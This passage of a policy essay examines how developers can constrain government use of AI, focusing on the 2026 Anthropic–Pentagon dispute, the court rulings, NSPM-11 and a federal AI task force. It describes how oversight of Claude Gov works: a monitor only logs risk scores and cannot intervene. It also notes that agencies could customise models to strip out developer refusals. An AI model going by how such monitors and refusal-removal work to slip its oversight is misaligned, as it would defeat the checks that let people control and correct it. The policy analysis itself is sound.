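Developers could make the model refuse only in very clear cases. It would then refuse an order to rig an election, but would probably help with a surveillance programme that had a plausible legal memorandum. Alternatively, the model could carry out doubtful orders and report them to an inspector general. A mistaken report would take the inspector some time to read but wouldn't stop an operation. Reporting raises p, the chance of detection, but doesn't prevent the harm.

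If a model refuses an order, an agency could also try another company's model. Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from several independent providers, so that one compromised system can't control everything. That is sensible protection against secret loyalty, but it also makes each model's refusal less important.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 a dispute over two contract clauses tested how far a developer can limit a government's use of its AI. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defence agencies adopted Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

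That autumn the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the department's terms. Otherwise, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

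Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws.

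Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions. On surveillance, it argued that AI allows things that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), supported Anthropic in court, arguing that existing law does not adequately protect people in the United States when agencies apply AI to huge collections of sensitive data. On weapons, Anthropic said Claude was not yet reliable enough.

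The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful operations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memo by Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, which cited Anthropic's ability to change the model's guardrails. The memo also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, which made Michael doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, agreed with the Pentagon, arguing that a military that depends on an AI supplier faces too much uncertainty if the supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

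Both sides have a point about civilian control. Hegseth is a civilian appointed by an elected president, and Anthropic's managers are not accountable to voters. But "all lawful uses" lets the executive largely decide the limits by interpreting the law itself, as it already does with purchased location data. A company is a poor substitute for Congress in setting such limits, but Congress had not done so.

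The courts have split:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| March 3 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| August 27 | A San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, sets aside one designation and blocks Trump's government-wide ban |
| September 25 | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation, 2–1 |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

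Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after punishing it, which did not suggest that officials feared sabotage.

The appeals court was applying a broader law. The majority held that "supply chain risk" includes the risk that a company will manipulate a product to prevent the government from using it, even with good intentions. Anthropic had said that it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges answered that it shapes Claude by training each new version, and that the military can't use AI that is never updated. They rejected the retaliation claim because they believed the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions.

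Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

The designation that the appeals court upheld therefore remains in force, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take up the case, because that court has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

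### Models for classified work

The case also made public some details of Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users that the Pentagon has used since March 2025. The usage policy for the Pentagon's work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, and had fewer restrictions than the policy for commercial customers.

Commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene as it happens. On Claude Gov, a monitor only records a risk score for each request. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't change what the model does. Anthropic also can't directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude, and has no technical means of enforcing its policy.

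So the limits that caused the dispute were only promises. If an agency had broken the ban on mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have found out only if somebody told it. In the first section's model, the company's p was close to zero, and it could only have sued or withdrawn its product. How Claude Gov would respond to a clearly unlawful order depends instead on its training, about which little is public.

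This makes the dispute a weaker example of a developer controlling AI than it first appears. The Pentagon objected mainly to what Anthropic might do in future versions, and the appeals court accepted that concern. The government could use the same reasoning against any developer that trained a model to refuse unlawful orders, by calling those refusals a risk.

### The June memorandum

Trump set out a general policy on June 5 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It tells national security agencies to make sure no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, as far as the law permits. An agency head can grant exceptions for up to a year but must report them to two of the president's advisers.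 The memorandum does not require a report to Congress.

It also forbids agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. It calls for "steerable" AI, whose internal behaviour people can shape towards given objectives, and allows agencies to customise commercial models or build their own. But the public text doesn't specify whether an AI should refuse an unlawful order from a superior. Agencies could customise their AI to make it more law-abiding, or to remove refusals that a developer had put in.

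In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials assess the policy. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks it settles who controls an AI system in use but not whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful. He wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law. Michael Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, approves of making people in the chain of command accountable, which he sees as mostly continuing President Biden's policy. But he warns that this works only if those people respect checks and balances, and he doubts that everyone will trust the Trump White House to do so.

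The memorandum does a lot to reduce developers' power over the agencies, but very little to help anyone outside the executive check how the agencies use AI. If an agency head and the president agree on a doubtful programme, both can comply with the policy as they interpret it.

### The October task force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal AI policy and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Trump has been trying to rebrand AI, and the task force's name, the "Super Intelligence Force", refers to AI in general rather than ASI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

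The task force's members include Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes Ferguson as leading it with Clayton. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that by mid-October the group was focusing on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

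Putting an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy could widen the intelligence agencies' autonomy. Clayton coordinates agencies that want to use AI, tells the president about threats from AI, and now helps decide how the government treats the companies that supply it. He might be lenient with a company whose models the agencies need, or exaggerate a threat that would justify giving the agencies more control. Truman's 1949 committee on domestic intelligence is a discouraging precedent because it mainly strengthened Hoover.

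But Clayton's position is much weaker than Hoover's was. He had his Senate confirmation hearing only in July 2026, so he has had no time to outlast his superiors or collect decades of files. He shares the task force with the vice president and a Cabinet secretary, and the president can dismiss him. For now, the task force probably adds more to the president's power, mainly over the AI companies, than to the intelligence chief's. None of its announced members comes from Congress, so it gives legislators no new way to learn what the agencies do with AI.
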